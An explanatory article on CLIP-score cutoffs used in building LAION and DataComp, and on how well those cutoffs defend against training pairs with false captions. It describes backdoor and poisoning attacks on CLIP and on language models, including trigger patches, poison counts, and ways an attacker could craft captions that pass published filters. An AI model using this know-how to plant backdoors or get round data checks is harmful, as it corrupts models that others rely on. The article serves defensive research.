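# CLIP-score thresholds as a defense against training pairs with mismatched captions

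## CLIP scores, mismatched captions and how a filter is judged

Many models that classify, search or generate images learn from pairs of pictures and captions. Software collects these pairs from web pages by the million or the billion, and no person checks them. Much of the text, such as file names or lists of camera settings, is useless as a description. Builders of large open datasets such as LAION and DataComp therefore run the pairs through CLIP, a model that OpenAI published in 2021, and drop those whose image and caption get too low a similarity score. Each project chooses its own cutoff with data quality in mind.

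The same filtering step could also defend against data poisoning, in which an attacker plants examples in the training data so that the finished model makes a particular mistake. The simplest way to poison image-caption data is to attach a false caption to an image. A filter that drops pairs with low image-caption similarity might remove these examples, but how well it works depends on what the score measures and how few planted pairs an attacker needs.

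### How CLIP scores a pair

CLIP has two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a vector (a list of numbers), and a text encoder turns a caption into a vector of the same length. In *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, Radford, Kim and colleagues (2021) trained the two together on 400 million image-caption pairs from the public internet. To cover many subjects, they searched for pairs whose text contained one of 500,000 words and phrases, and took at most 20,000 pairs for each.

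Training runs on batches. In a batch of N pairs there are N × N ways to put an image with a caption, of which N are real and N² − N are wrong. The training procedure adjusts both encoders so that the real pairings get similar vectors and the wrong ones get dissimilar vectors. Radford and colleagues used batches of 32,768, so in a single step every image stood against its own caption and 32,767 others. Yang, Gao and Mirzasoleiman (2023), in *Robust Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training against Data Poisoning and Backdoor Attacks*, write out the quantity that training minimizes. With $s_{jk}$ for the similarity between image $j$ and caption $k$, it is

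$$L = -\frac{1}{2N}\sum_{j=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{jj}/T}}{\sum_{k} e^{s_{jk}/T}} \;-\; \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\log\frac{e^{s_{kk}/T}}{\sum_{j} e^{s_{jk}/T}}$$

The first sum is small when each image is closest to its own caption, and the second is small when each caption is closest to its own image. The temperature, $T$, sets how much a small difference in similarity affects the sums. Training adjusts it along with the encoders.

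The similarity itself is the CLIP score. For an image $x$ and a caption $y$, with image encoder $f$ and text encoder $g$, it is the cosine of the angle between the two vectors:

$$s(x,y) = \frac{f(x)\cdot g(y)}{\lVert f(x)\rVert\,\lVert g(y)\rVert}$$

A cosine can lie anywhere from −1 to 1, but CLIP scores occupy a much narrower band. In *CLIPScore*, Hessel, Holtzman and colleagues (2021) used the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP to grade captions. They never observed a negative value and generally found values between roughly zero and 0.4. The temperature helps to explain why good pairs do not score near 1. Radford and colleagues let it fall as low as 0.01. At that setting, a caption whose cosine is just 0.05 higher than another's gets about 148 times the weight in the formula, since $e^{5} \approx 148$. Training can go well while the real pairs have modest cosines, because the loss depends on how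 far they score above the other captions in the batch, not on the cosine itself.

A cutoff compares every pair's CLIP score with one fixed number, whatever the picture shows, but CLIP's training objective doesn't force good pairs on different subjects to score at the same level. The range of scores can also shift from one CLIP model to another, so a cutoff that suits one model may not suit the next.

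Published CLIP scores use several conventions, which are easy to confuse. The table shows one pair's score, a raw cosine of 0.28, in each convention.

| Convention | Formula | Value for this pair | Pairs that a filter drops |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw cosine | s | 0.28 | those below the cutoff |
| Cosine times 100 | 100 × s | 28 | those below the cutoff |
| Cosine distance | 1 − s | 0.72 | those above the cutoff |
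| CLIPScore metric | 2.5 × max(s, 0) | 0.70 | those below the cutoff |

The last two values are close by coincidence. A higher CLIPScore means a better match, while a higher cosine distance means a worse one. Hessel and colleagues chose the factor of 2.5 to spread the observed values over the range from 0 to 1. They also recommend starting each caption with "A photo depicts", which can change the score slightly. *Faster Diffusion* (2023), a paper on speeding up image generators, notes that some works report values around 0.75 and others around 0.3, and that the only difference is the rescaling.

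### False captions and true ones

A mismatched-caption poison, or dirty-label poison, is a malicious training pair whose caption does not describe its image. An example is a photo of a deer captioned "a red pickup truck on a farm road". A model trained on enough such pairs will group that deer with trucks.

A matched-caption or clean-label poison has a caption that still plausibly describes the image. For example, a photo of a school bus with a small checkerboard sticker in one corner might have the accurate caption "a yellow school bus at the curb". If the sticker appears on many buses and nowhere else, a model may learn to associate it with buses and later classify a dog with the same sticker as a bus. This is a backdoor, a behavior that appears only when an input carries a trigger the attacker chose.

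A similarity cutoff should stop the deer, because CLIP is trained largely to push apart images and captions that do not belong together. Every training batch was full of wrong pairings like a deer with a truck caption. A cutoff has no basis for removing the bus, since a low score is evidence of a bad description and the bus's caption describes it well.

Hessel and colleagues provide some evidence that CLIP separates right captions from wrong ones. In one test, each image had two human-written captions, one correct and one wrong, and the correct caption scored higher 99.3 percent of the time. In a harder test, the wrong caption differed from the correct one by a single noun phrase, such as "bicycle" instead of "motorcycle". The correct caption scored higher in 87.2 percent of those cases, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Gross mismatches should therefore be easy to detect, and near misses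 harder. However, both tests compare two captions for the same picture, while a filter compares each pair's score with a cutoff. Even a scorer that ranks captions almost perfectly could give a dull but correct pair a lower score than a mismatched pair elsewhere in the pool.

Yang and colleagues noticed a related pattern inside the model under attack. Early in training, similarity rises faster for clean pairs than for poisoned ones. Their explanation is that the many correctly captioned deer images reinforce one another, while a deer image with a truck caption has no such reinforcement. The gap does not last if the attack works, because the model has then learned to match the image with the false caption. A filter therefore needs scores from a model that has not learned the same false pairs.

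### How few poisons are enough

The threat goes back to *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning* (Carlini and Terzis, 2021). In the paper's basic attack, the attacker picks one image and one wrong label, collects captions that fit the label, and adds the image to the training data once with each caption. For the label "basketball", a caption might be "A photo of a kid playing with a basketball". The attacker can find captions by searching the training set's text for the label.

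Training can bring a mismatched pair together by moving the image's vector toward the caption's or the caption's vector toward the image's, but only the first helps this attacker. Pairing one image with many different captions favors that result, because moving the single image vector is easier than moving all the caption vectors.

Carlini and Terzis tested the attack on Conceptual Captions, a dataset of 3 million web images with captions. They trained 32 models and classified the chosen image in the usual CLIP way, by finding which of 1,000 short class descriptions matched it best. With three poisoned pairs among the 3 million, the models gave the image the attacker's label about 40 percent of the time. With 15 poisoned pairs in a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photos, the attack succeeded about 20 percent of the time.

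A backdoor takes more poisoned pairs, because it has to work on any image that carries the trigger. Carlini and Terzis used a checkerboard patch of 16 by 16 pixels, which covers about half a percent of the picture. They added it to many different images and captioned them with the target label, so these were mismatched-caption poisons too. With 300 such pairs, or 0.01 percent of the data, the backdoor worked about 50 percent of the time. None of the poisoned models had a statistically significant drop in ordinary accuracy, so a routine performance check would not have exposed them.

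Carlini and Terzis then varied the amount of clean data. With 300 poisons, the attack's success stayed almost constant from 50,000 training pairs to 3 million, although the poisoned share fell sixtyfold. With 75 poisons, it held steady up to a million pairs but weakened at two and three million. This suggests that above a certain number of poisons, adding clean data does little to dilute the attack. They trained eight models for each setting and, to save computing time, measured success indirectly, by how much more alike two images became once both carried the patch.

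Carlini and Terzis remark that the cleaning dataset builders already did, such as removing duplicate images, is "not intended to be a security mechanism". Its purpose is to remove obvious label noise, and an attacker can get past duplicate removal by adding faint random noise to each copy of the image. Builders did not design similarity cutoffs against an adversary either, but the noise trick is less of a threat to them. A deer with faint noise over it is still a poor match for a truck caption, and a mismatched-caption poison resembles the obvious label noise that cleaning is meant to remove.

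These are early results on small models and datasets. The main network in the scaling experiments had about 29 million parameters, and 3 million training pairs is less than one percent of the number Radford and colleagues used. Among these small models, larger ones were easier to backdoor. A model with 1 million parameters never learned the backdoor, one with 5 million learned it in some runs, and one with 30 million learned it consistently.

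Newer work on CLIP has found similar results. *ToxicTextCLIP* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) trained models on 1 million pairs and attacked 24 chosen images with 35 false captions each. On data from Conceptual Captions, the attack succeeded for 23 of the 24 images (95.83 percent), and using more than 35 captions per image did not improve the result. The study also planted backdoors that make a search return pictures of the attacker's choice when the query contains a certain phrase. With 50 to 75 poisons, such pictures appeared in the top five or top ten results more than 80 percent of the time. On noisier Flickr data, reaching that rate took 75 to 250 poisons. The study gives more precise counts, but again for a small model, so it doesn't establish what happens at full scale.

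The best evidence on how poisoning scales comes from language models. In *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025) trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters on text that included documents meant to make a model produce gibberish after a trigger phrase. At every size, 250 of these documents were enough, even though the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. A hundred were too few at any size. For the 13-billion-parameter model, the 250 documents made up 0.00016 percent of the training text. Anthropic, which took part in the study, cautions that the pattern may not hold for larger models or more harmful behavior, and concludes that defenses must work "even for a constant number of poisoned samples".

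None of these experiments trained a CLIP model on hundreds of millions of pairs. The claim that a few hundred false captions would be enough at that scale is a reasonable extrapolation from small image models and much larger text models, which behaved similarly.

### What a filter catches and what it costs

Suppose a pool contains $P$ poisoned pairs and $C$ clean ones, and a filter drops every pair that scores below a cutoff $\theta$. Three quantities describe the result.

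$$\text{poison recall}(\theta) = \frac{\text{poisons with } s < \theta}{P}$$

$$\text{clean loss}(\theta) = \frac{\text{clean pairs with } s < \theta}{C}$$

$$\text{precision}(\theta) = \frac{\text{poisons with } s < \theta}{\text{all pairs with } s < \theta}$$

Recall is the share of poisoned pairs that the filter removes. Clean loss, or the false positive rate, is the share of clean pairs that it removes. Precision is the share of removed pairs that were poisoned.

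Raising the cutoff can increase recall and clean loss but never lower them. A filter that drops everything has a recall of 100 percent, so recall means little without the clean loss beside it. *TraceGuard* (Li, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) reports both, and compares measures by how much poison each one detects at a clean loss of 5 percent.

Raising the cutoff can increase or decrease precision, which depends heavily on how common the poisoned pairs are. When they are rare, precision can be close to zero even for a filter that removes nearly all of them. Low precision matters a great deal to anyone who wants to treat the discarded pairs as suspects, though it may not matter to a dataset builder who meant to discard low-scoring pairs anyway. Li and colleagues warn that the removal of a pair doesn't prove bad intent by whoever supplied it.

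Some dataset builders set the cutoff as a share of the pool to keep rather than as a fixed score. If they keep the top half and poisons are rare, the filter discards about 50 percent of the clean pairs, and its recall (the share of poisons it removes) depends on where the poisons rank. Discarding half the pool at random would remove about half the poisons, so a similarity cutoff is useful as a defense only to the extent that its recall exceeds the share of clean pairs it discards.

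These figures describe the data, but the defender is mainly concerned with the model. Attack success rate is the share of test cases in which the trained model does what the attacker wanted. Studies define a test case differently. In Carlini and Terzis's attack on a single image, each of the 32 trained models was a case, while in Yao and colleagues' attack on chosen images, each of the 24 targets was a case. Success rates from different papers are therefore seldom comparable, and it is more informative to compare a model trained on filtered data with the same model trained without the filter.

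An attack can still succeed after a filter with high recall has removed most of the poisons. If success depends on the number of poisons that reach training, the model is protected only if few survive the filter. The number of survivors is $P \times (1 - \text{recall})$, so high recall is enough only when $P$ is small. A filter that removes 90 percent of 3,000 poisons leaves 300. Carlini and Terzis put that many directly into the training set and got a working backdoor about half the time. Li and colleagues observed the effect in an attack where a filter found about 91 percent of the poisons. The attack still succeeded 78.98 percent of the time after those were removed, compared with 1.55 percent when all the poisons were removed.

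A similarity cutoff lets through the poisons whose captions best fit their images. These might be weaker than the rest, because a caption that partly fits its image teaches less of the false association. For instance, Carlini and Terzis's text search also turned up "basketball hoop with no net on side of rural home", which would fit a photo of a farmhouse fairly well and has little to do with basketballs. But an attacker who knows about the filter can look for captions that pass it and still do the damage, and poison counts from experiments without a filter don't show how many such captions the attack would need.

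## The cutoffs used to build LAION and DataComp

Which false captions get through depends first on the cutoff. LAION, a non-profit research network, drops every pair below a fixed score, while DataComp, a research benchmark for dataset design, ranks a pool of pairs by score and keeps the highest-scoring fraction.

### LAION-400M

LAION and DataComp both take their raw image-caption pairs from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Each caption is the image's alt text, a short description in the page's HTML that screen readers read aloud to blind visitors. Whoever publishes a page controls both the image and its alt text, so anyone can plant a deer photo with a truck caption by publishing a page that Common Crawl archives.

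Schuhmann, Vencu and colleagues (2021), in *LAION-400M*, describe these steps:

1. Software searches Common Crawl's metadata files for image tags with alt text and downloads the images.
2. It drops pairs whose alt text has fewer than five characters or whose image file is smaller than 5 KB.
3. It drops a pair if it has already collected the same web address with the same alt text.
4. It computes the CLIP score and drops every pair below 0.3.
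5. It uses the CLIP vectors to find and remove illegal content.

This left 413 million pairs. The deer would pass the length, size and duplicate checks. Only the fourth step compares the caption with the picture. The duplicate check also doesn't stop Carlini and Terzis's basic attack, which pairs one image with many captions, because the same image with a new caption counts as a new pair.

The paper says only that the cutoff was based on human inspection. The project's announcement, *LAION-400-MILLION OPEN DATASET* (Schuhmann, 2021), gives more detail. The team scored pairs with OpenAI's ViT-B/32, the same version that Hessel and colleagues used. They tried several cutoffs and had people judge how well the surviving texts fit their images. Cutoffs of 0.28 and 0.29 often looked acceptable too, but the team chose 0.3 to be conservative.

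Later papers give different values for LAION-400M's cutoff. *T-MARS* (2023), which proposes a different filter, gives 0.281, while *Multimodal Deep Learning* (2023), an overview of the field, gives 0.3. The correct value is 0.3, which appears in both of LAION's own accounts. The 0.281 figure may come from DataComp, where it is the ViT-B/32 score that separates the top 30 percent of the pool from the rest.

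Neither of LAION's accounts reports how many candidates the cutoff removed. According to the announcement, the team checked 3,456 pairs from the finished dataset and found three bad captions, or 0.09 percent. That is an excellent match rate for training, but across 413 million pairs it implies roughly 360,000 bad captions above the cutoff. An estimate from three cases is very rough, and nearly all of these captions are presumably accidents. Still, if an attacker had added 300 poisoned pairs, as many as Carlini and Terzis used for their backdoor, a random sample of 3,456 pairs would have had about a 1 in 400 chance of containing any of them.

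### LAION-5B

*LAION-5B* (Schuhmann, Beaumont and colleagues, 2022) describes the successor dataset, which is about 14 times as large. Its pipeline kept the main steps and added language detection. The software sorts the extracted alt text into English, another language, or no clear language. The last group consists largely of short texts such as product and place names. The same OpenAI model as before scores English captions, and a multilingual version of CLIP scores all others.

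| Dataset | Scorer | Cutoff | Pairs kept |
|---|---|---|---|
| LAION-400M | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.30 | 413 million |
| LAION-5B, English | OpenAI ViT-B/32 | 0.28 | 2.32 billion |
| LAION-5B, other languages | Multilingual CLIP | 0.26 | 2.26 billion |
| LAION-5B, no clear language | Multilingual CLIP | 0.26 | 1.27 billion |

The cutoff for English is thus one of the values that the LAION-400M team had considered and rejected as less conservative. *LAION-5B* (Beaumont, 2022), the dataset's announcement, says that the team again chose both cutoffs by human inspection. The lower cutoff for other languages may not make the filter looser, because the two models may score on different scales. But an attacker can choose between the two filters, since a false caption in Spanish is scored by a different model and held to a different cutoff than the same caption in English. The Spanish caption will not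 reach a model trained only on the English subset, however.

Schuhmann, Beaumont and their co-workers report that CLIP filtering removed around 90 percent of an original 50 billion images. Nearly all of the 50 billion were presumably unpoisoned, so the filtering also removed around 90 percent of the clean images. Beaumont calls the figure an estimate, and it may include other losses, such as dead links, because the paper elsewhere describes the 50 billion as the images available in Common Crawl, where many links no longer work. In DataComp's pool, which contains only images that downloaded successfully, a ViT-B/32 cutoff of about 0.28 removes 70 percent.

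The team scored pairs with ViT-B/32 partly because OpenAI had not yet released its larger CLIP models when the collection began, and they kept it for consistency. The small model is also much faster. One graphics processor handled 1,800 samples a second with it, compared with 312 for the larger ViT-L/14. Schuhmann and colleagues acknowledge that a small scorer may keep more pairs whose image and text have little or no connection, and may wrongly remove some good ones. They were concerned about noise in the data, but the same mistakes would also help poisoned pairs with mismatched captions get through the filter.

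### DataComp

*DataComp* (Gadre, Ilharco and colleagues, 2023) set out to measure what LAION's team had judged by eye. Its benchmark holds the training code and compute fixed, so differences between the trained models come from the data.

DataComp began with about 88 billion distinct pairs of image addresses and alt texts from Common Crawl. It tried to download 40 billion of the images and succeeded with 16.8 billion. Removing sexual or otherwise unsafe material left about 13.6 billion pairs, and removing images that nearly duplicated the benchmark's test images left 13.1 billion. A random selection of 12.8 billion became the pool, CommonPool. Each pair comes with its CLIP score, but the pool has no cutoff. Three smaller pools, of 1.28 billion, 128 million and 12.8 million pairs, are random subsets of it.

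The main CLIP filter keeps the 30 percent of pairs that score highest with ViT-L/14, which corresponds to a cutoff of 0.243. Gadre and colleagues also tried keeping many other shares and trained a new model on each resulting dataset. The table shows how accurately the models trained on data filtered with ViT-L/14 classified pictures from ImageNet, a standard test with 1,000 categories, without any extra training on it. The ViT-B/32 column shows how much higher that model's cutoff must be to keep the same share.

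| Share kept | ViT-B/32 cutoff | ViT-L/14 cutoff | Accuracy, 128-million pool | Accuracy, 1.28-billion pool |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3% | 0.358 | 0.334 | 6.5% | not given |
| 10% | 0.325 | 0.295 | 19.8% | 52.8% |
| 20% | 0.300 | 0.266 | 26.0% | 57.0% |
| 30% | 0.281 | 0.243 | 27.3% | 57.8% |
| 40% | 0.263 | 0.222 | 26.2% | 56.4% |
| 50% | 0.247 | 0.203 | 25.4% | 54.8% |
| 75% | 0.215 | 0.160 | 21.2% | not given |
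| 90% | 0.193 | 0.129 | 18.8% | not given |
| 100% | none | none | 17.6% | 45.9% |

In both pools, the trained models' accuracy peaks when the filter keeps about 30 percent of the pairs, and it changes little between 20 and 40 percent. LAION's cutoffs, which people picked by looking at captions, are also near the peak. In the 1.28-billion pool, a ViT-B/32 cutoff of 0.3 kept a fifth of the pairs and gave 57.9 percent accuracy, while a cutoff of 0.281 kept 30 percent and gave 57.8 percent.

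The benchmark's best results come from the full pool of 12.8 billion pairs, where Gadre and colleagues tested fewer filters.

| Filter on the 12.8-billion pool | Pairs kept | ImageNet accuracy | Average over 38 tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12.8 billion | 72.3% | 62.1% |
| LAION-5B's rule for English (ViT-B/32, 0.28) | 1.3 billion | 75.5% | 63.6% |
| Top 30% by ViT-B/32 | 3.84 billion | 76.4% | 63.8% |
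| Top 25% by ViT-L/14 | 3.2 billion | 76.8% | 63.7% |
| Top 30% by ViT-L/14 | 3.84 billion | 76.4% | 65.0% |
| Top 30% by ViT-L/14, plus image clustering | 1.4 billion | 79.2% | 66.3% |

The best filter, which produced the dataset DataComp-1B, beats the unfiltered pool by 6.9 percentage points on ImageNet. Filtering by CLIP score alone adds at most 4.5 points. The rest comes from a second filter, which drops non-English and very short captions, sorts the remaining images into 100,000 clusters by their CLIP vectors, and keeps only the clusters closest to an ImageNet training image. Because ImageNet is also the test, some of the gain may come from choosing images of the subjects it covers. The gain across all 38 tests is smaller, at 4.2 points. The clustering step does little against poisoning because it never compares an image with its caption.

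These results only partly support the LAION team's hope that a larger scorer would produce better data. At a 30 percent share of the full pool, the two scorers tied on ImageNet, and ViT-L/14 led by 1.2 points in the average score. In the 128-million pool, the smaller scorer did slightly better.

### When losing clean pairs helps

The models trained on the remaining pairs were better, although throwing away 70 percent of legitimate data would normally make a security tool useless. Gadre and colleagues' experiments with random subsets help explain why. In the 128-million pool, a random half of the pairs gave 17.1 percent accuracy, nearly matching the whole pool's 17.6, while the half with the highest CLIP scores gave 25.4. In the 1.28-billion pool, even a random tenth gave 42.6 percent, compared with 45.9 for everything. Web pairs are so plentiful that a filter can discard many of them with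 little loss of accuracy, and removing the worst ones improves it.

Li and colleagues allow a filter to lose at most 5 percent of clean pairs, which makes sense if every clean pair is worth keeping. But dataset builders already discard 70 percent or more of their pairs for reasons unrelated to security, so a filter can exceed that limit and still be acceptable. A similarity score that catches few poisons at the 5 percent limit could catch many more at the builders' cutoffs.

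The benefit of filtering shrinks when a model trains for longer. On the smallest pool, keeping the top 30 percent by ViT-L/14 score doubled accuracy from 2.5 to 5.1 percent, but after ten times as much training, the unfiltered pool was ahead, with 10.2 percent against 8.8. On the 128-million pool, with ViT-B/32 as the scorer, the top 30 percent still did better after the longer training, but its lead fell from 10.9 points to 6.6. This is probably because a model gains less from a small dataset after many repetitions. A builder with more computing power who tunes the cutoff purely for quality may therefore loosen it and let in more poisoned pairs. A strict cutoff also removes a larger share of pairs with non-English captions, because they tend to score lower.

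Strict filtering also makes each surviving poison appear more often in training, because DataComp fixes the number of examples a model sees, counting repeats. At the largest scale that number is 12.8 billion, so a model goes through the unfiltered pool once, the top 30 percent just over three times, and DataComp-1B about nine times. Filtering therefore reduces the total number of times that poisons appear only if it removes a larger share of poisons than of clean pairs. For example, if keeping the top 30 percent removes 950 of 1,000 poisons, the 50 survivors appear about 167 times in all, compared with 1,000 times without the filter. DataComp's experiments don't test whether repeating one poison does as much harm as adding several different ones.

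Gadre and colleagues also tried removing the pairs with the highest scores. On the two smallest pools, dropping the top 1, 2 or 5 percent in addition to the bottom 70 percent changed the average result by less than a point in either direction. An upper limit would therefore do little harm to average performance, and it might remove poisoned pairs that an attacker has tuned to score unusually high.

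### Fixed scores and fixed shares

With a fixed cutoff, a pair's fate depends only on its own score. Adding poisons to the pool does not change which clean pairs survive. With a fixed share, every pair competes with the others, and the cutoff moves when the pool changes. Let $C$ and $P$ be the numbers of clean and poisoned pairs, and let $G_c(\theta)$ and $G_p(\theta)$ be the shares of each that score at or above $\theta$. A filter that keeps a share $q$ of the pool uses the cutoff that satisfies

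$$C\,G_c(\theta) + P\,G_p(\theta) = q\,(C+P)$$

At web scale, keeping a fixed share of pairs works almost exactly like using a fixed score cutoff. If an attacker adds a million poisoned pairs to CommonPool and the filter keeps the top 30 percent, the effect depends on how those pairs score. If they all score too low to be kept, they still enlarge the pool, which lowers the cutoff enough to admit 300,000 more clean pairs. If they all score high enough to be kept, they displace 700,000 clean pairs. Either way, the change is less than 0.02 percent of the data kept. To let weaker matches through by lowering the cutoff from 0.243 to 0.222, an attacker would have to add about 4.3 billion low-scoring pairs.

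A fixed cutoff and a rule that keeps a top percentage can give very different results on a small dataset. If 2,000 of 10,000 pairs are poisoned, a filter that keeps the top 90 percent must keep 9,000 pairs. Only 8,000 are clean, so at least 1,000 poisoned pairs remain even if the scorer ranks them all last. A fixed cutoff above all the poisoned pairs' scores would remove all 2,000. Any paper that poisons a large part of a small dataset in its tests therefore needs to state which rule it used.

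A fixed cutoff does not transfer well between CLIP models or data sources. In CommonPool, a cutoff of 0.28 keeps about 30 percent of the pairs with ViT-B/32 but less than 20 percent with ViT-L/14. Gadre and colleagues measured an average ViT-B/32 score of 0.306 in CC12M, a collection of cleaned web captions, and 0.262 in a set of 15 million captioned Flickr photos. LAION-5B's cutoff for English would reject a Flickr pair with the average score, even though nobody had tampered with it. A filter that kept the top 30 percent of each source would adjust to this difference, but it would also discard many good pairs from CC12M.

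An attacker can anticipate both rules. OpenAI released both scorers publicly and LAION published its cutoffs, so anyone can score a planned poison before putting it online. DataComp's rule is slightly less predictable because the cutoff depends on the pool. But Gadre and colleagues published the equivalent scores and the score of every pair in CommonPool, and a new crawl of similar pages would probably produce a similar cutoff.

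### Poison tests and current practice

Neither project reports testing its filter on deliberately poisoned data. LAION-5B's pipeline did remove "potentially malicious" images, but this appears to refer to attacks on the software that processes them. Beaumont describes dropping images whose resolution was high enough to overload the system. DataComp's explicit measure against poisoning is a cryptographic hash of each image, which reveals whether the file has changed since the project indexed it but not whether its caption was false from the start.

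The old cutoffs matter because people still use the datasets. *Principles and Practice of Deep Representation Learning* (2026), a textbook, describes the LAION family as the most common choice for open replications and extensions of CLIP. LAION has released a revised version, Re-LAION-5B, without the links to suspected child sexual abuse material that partner organizations had identified up to July 2024. LAION's website lists 5.5 billion pairs in that version. The revision removed links from a collection already filtered in 2021–2022, so a model trained on it in 2026 still depends on the cutoffs of 0.28 and 0.26.

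Builders use other filters besides the CLIP score. The textbook lists minimum caption lengths and image sizes, language identification, and removal of duplicates and potentially malicious content. *T-MARS* describes Text Match, a filter that drops images containing text that overlaps with the caption, so that models learn from what a picture shows instead of the words printed in it. Some newer datasets replace OpenAI's CLIP with a data filtering network, a model trained specifically to choose good pairs.

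Most of these additions would not remove the deer photo with the truck caption. The caption is long enough and in English, the pair is unique and harmless to software, and the photo contains no text. *Who's in and who's out?* (2024), a case study of DataComp's filter, calls CLIP scoring the main filtering step. It is also the only step in the LAION and DataComp pipelines that checks whether a caption matches its image.

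## Good pairs that score low and mismatched pairs that score high

Even when nobody is attacking the data, a similarity cutoff drops some pairs whose captions are correct, which is a drawback of filtering. It also keeps some pairs whose captions score well without describing the image.

### Which pairs the cutoff drops

In *Who's in and who's out?*, Rachel Hong and three co-authors audited DataComp's main CLIP filter, which keeps the 30 percent of pairs with the highest ViT-L/14 scores. They applied it to the benchmark's smallest pool and compared the share of pairs it kept from each group. The pool has no records about the people in it, so they inferred the groups from caption keywords, automatic guesses about faces, language detection and website locations.

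| Group of pairs | Share that passed |
|---|---|
| Whole pool | 30% |
| English captions | 48% |
| Captions in all other languages | about 20% |
| Captions with the word "woman" or "women" | 61% |
| Images of one face, grouped as male | 28% |
| Images of one face, grouped as female | 25% |
| Pairs from pornographic, violent or extremist websites | 25% |

English captions made up 35.5 percent of the pool, so captions in other languages must have passed at a rate of about 20 percent to give 30 percent overall. Filtering therefore raised the English share from about a third to more than half. Spanish, Dutch, French, Catalan, German and Portuguese had the next-highest pass rates, and rarer languages tended to do worse. A bias in this direction is expected because CLIP learned from English captions. Hong and colleagues think the same bias affects the non-English part of LAION-5B, but LAION scored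 those captions with a multilingual model, so DataComp's figures may not apply there.

Pairs from websites in Western countries also passed more often than pairs from elsewhere. The gap was smaller but still present when the audit was limited to English captions, so language is only part of the reason.

The differences between groups of people were smaller, with some exceptions. Captions containing "gay", "lesbian", "bisexual", "homosexual" or "transgender" passed much less often than captions with other identity words. Among 11,000 images with a single detected face, those that Amazon's face-analysis software labeled male passed 3.8 percentage points more often than those it labeled female. Male faces outnumbered female ones by 42 percent before filtering and by 64 percent afterwards. Images of girls passed more often than images of boys, but above the age of 20, images of men passed more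 often than images of women.

Hong and colleagues call this "exclusion amplification" because groups that were already rare in the pool lost a larger share of their pairs. Their results on race fit that description less well. Images grouped as Asian had the lowest pass rate, but those grouped as White had the second lowest, although they made up two thirds of the sample. Images grouped as Black had the highest pass rate.

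The extended version of *Who's in and who's out?* notes that a group whose pictures come mostly from websites with careless alt text would lose more pairs even to an unbiased scorer. Pass rates also don't show whether the dropped captions were correct. Many probably weren't, since a survey of a million popular home pages, cited in the audit, found useless alt text such as "blank" on 10.9 percent of the images that had alt text. The audit therefore measures clean loss, which includes pairs with bad captions as well as good ones. Clean loss was about 52 percent for English captions and 80 percent for the rest.

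The cutoff discards so many pairs that its precision is close to zero for rare poisons. If someone had planted 1,000 poisoned pairs in DataComp's full pool and the cutoff had caught every one, they would be among roughly 9 billion other discarded pairs.

### Why a correct caption can score low

In *Sieve*, Mahmoud, Elhoushi and colleagues give two examples of good pairs with low scores. A photo of an indoor swimming pool captioned "A view of the interior pool" scored 0.23, and a photo of the Sphinx captioned "The Great Sphinx of Giza" scored 0.25. The researchers suggest that such pairings were rare in CLIP's training data, or that similar images appeared there with noisier captions. The second explanation seems more likely for the Sphinx, because many tourists photograph it and caption their photos in different ways.

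An accurate caption can score low if it uses rare words, because CLIP learns from examples which text goes with which images. If the training data seldom paired a village's name or a technical term with a suitable picture, training had few chances to bring their vectors together. Stock-photo websites, by contrast, had by far the highest pass rate of any type of website in the DataComp audit, presumably because their captions describe pictures literally and in common words.

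Hong and colleagues think it plausible that the filter partly reproduces the makeup of CLIP's own training data. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, because the company has not released the data. *Data Selection Through Iterative Self-Filtering for Vision-Language Settings* (2026) warns of a related problem when a model helps choose data for its own further training. The model tends to keep examples that confirm what it has already learned, which can work against minority views.

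CLIP's text encoder accepts at most 77 tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and software usually cuts off the rest of a longer caption. *Graph-Based Captioning* (2024) avoids this by splitting longer captions into sentences, scoring each one and averaging the results. This covers the whole caption, but a true sentence about a small background detail may still lower the average.

The raw score also leaves out the comparison with other pairs that CLIP's training relies on. *CLIPLoss and Norm-Based Data Selection Methods for Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (2024) puts it back. In the notation of the training formula, the corrected value for pair $j$ is

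$$-s_{jj}+\frac{T}{2}\left(\log\sum_k e^{s_{jk}/T}+\log\sum_k e^{s_{kj}/T}\right)$$

averaged over ten random batches, and lower values are better. The part in parentheses is large when the image resembles many captions or the caption resembles many images. A vague caption that would suit thousands of pictures therefore loses credit, while an unusual pair that resembles little else gains some. On this measure a pair with a raw score of 0.25 can be a better match than one with 0.30.

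### Words printed in the picture

The best-documented source of misleadingly high scores is text inside images. In *Parrot Captions Teach CLIP to Spot Text*, Lin, He and colleagues (2023) ran text-recognition software on almost 2 billion images from the English part of LAION-5B and found printed text in 54.6 percent of them. Typical examples were book covers, posters, advertisements and presentation slides.

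They then looked for the same words in the captions. Across the whole collection, 15.4 percent of caption words also appeared in the image, or 30.5 percent when near matches counted, to allow for recognition errors. A third of the images shared at least one exact word with their caption. (The paper's introduction puts this last share at over 90 percent, which doesn't agree with its own counts.)

In CC12M, a set of web captions built without CLIP filtering, only 6.2 percent of caption words appeared in the image. This suggests that CLIP filtering favors pairs whose caption words appear in the image, although CC12M differs from the CLIP-filtered dataset in other ways too.

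To find out how much the printed words contributed to the score, Lin and colleagues painted over them, filled the gaps from the surrounding pixels, and scored the images again with ViT-B/32. Because painting over part of a picture could lower the score by itself, they also painted over patches in the shape of text from other images as a control.

| Version of the image | Average CLIP score |
|---|---|
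| Images that never had text | 0.322 |
| Images with text, unaltered | 0.336 |
| All text painted over | 0.297 |
| Control for all text | 0.326 |
| Only words shared with the caption painted over | 0.299 |
| Control for shared words | 0.334 |

Removing just the shared words lowered the score by 0.037, while the same sort of damage elsewhere lowered it by only 0.002. By the ViT-B/32 cutoffs for DataComp's pool, the average image with text would drop from the top tenth to just outside the top fifth. It would still pass LAION-5B's English cutoff of 0.28 but no longer pass LAION-400M's cutoff of 0.30. Some images, however, scored higher without their text because the words had nothing to do with the caption.

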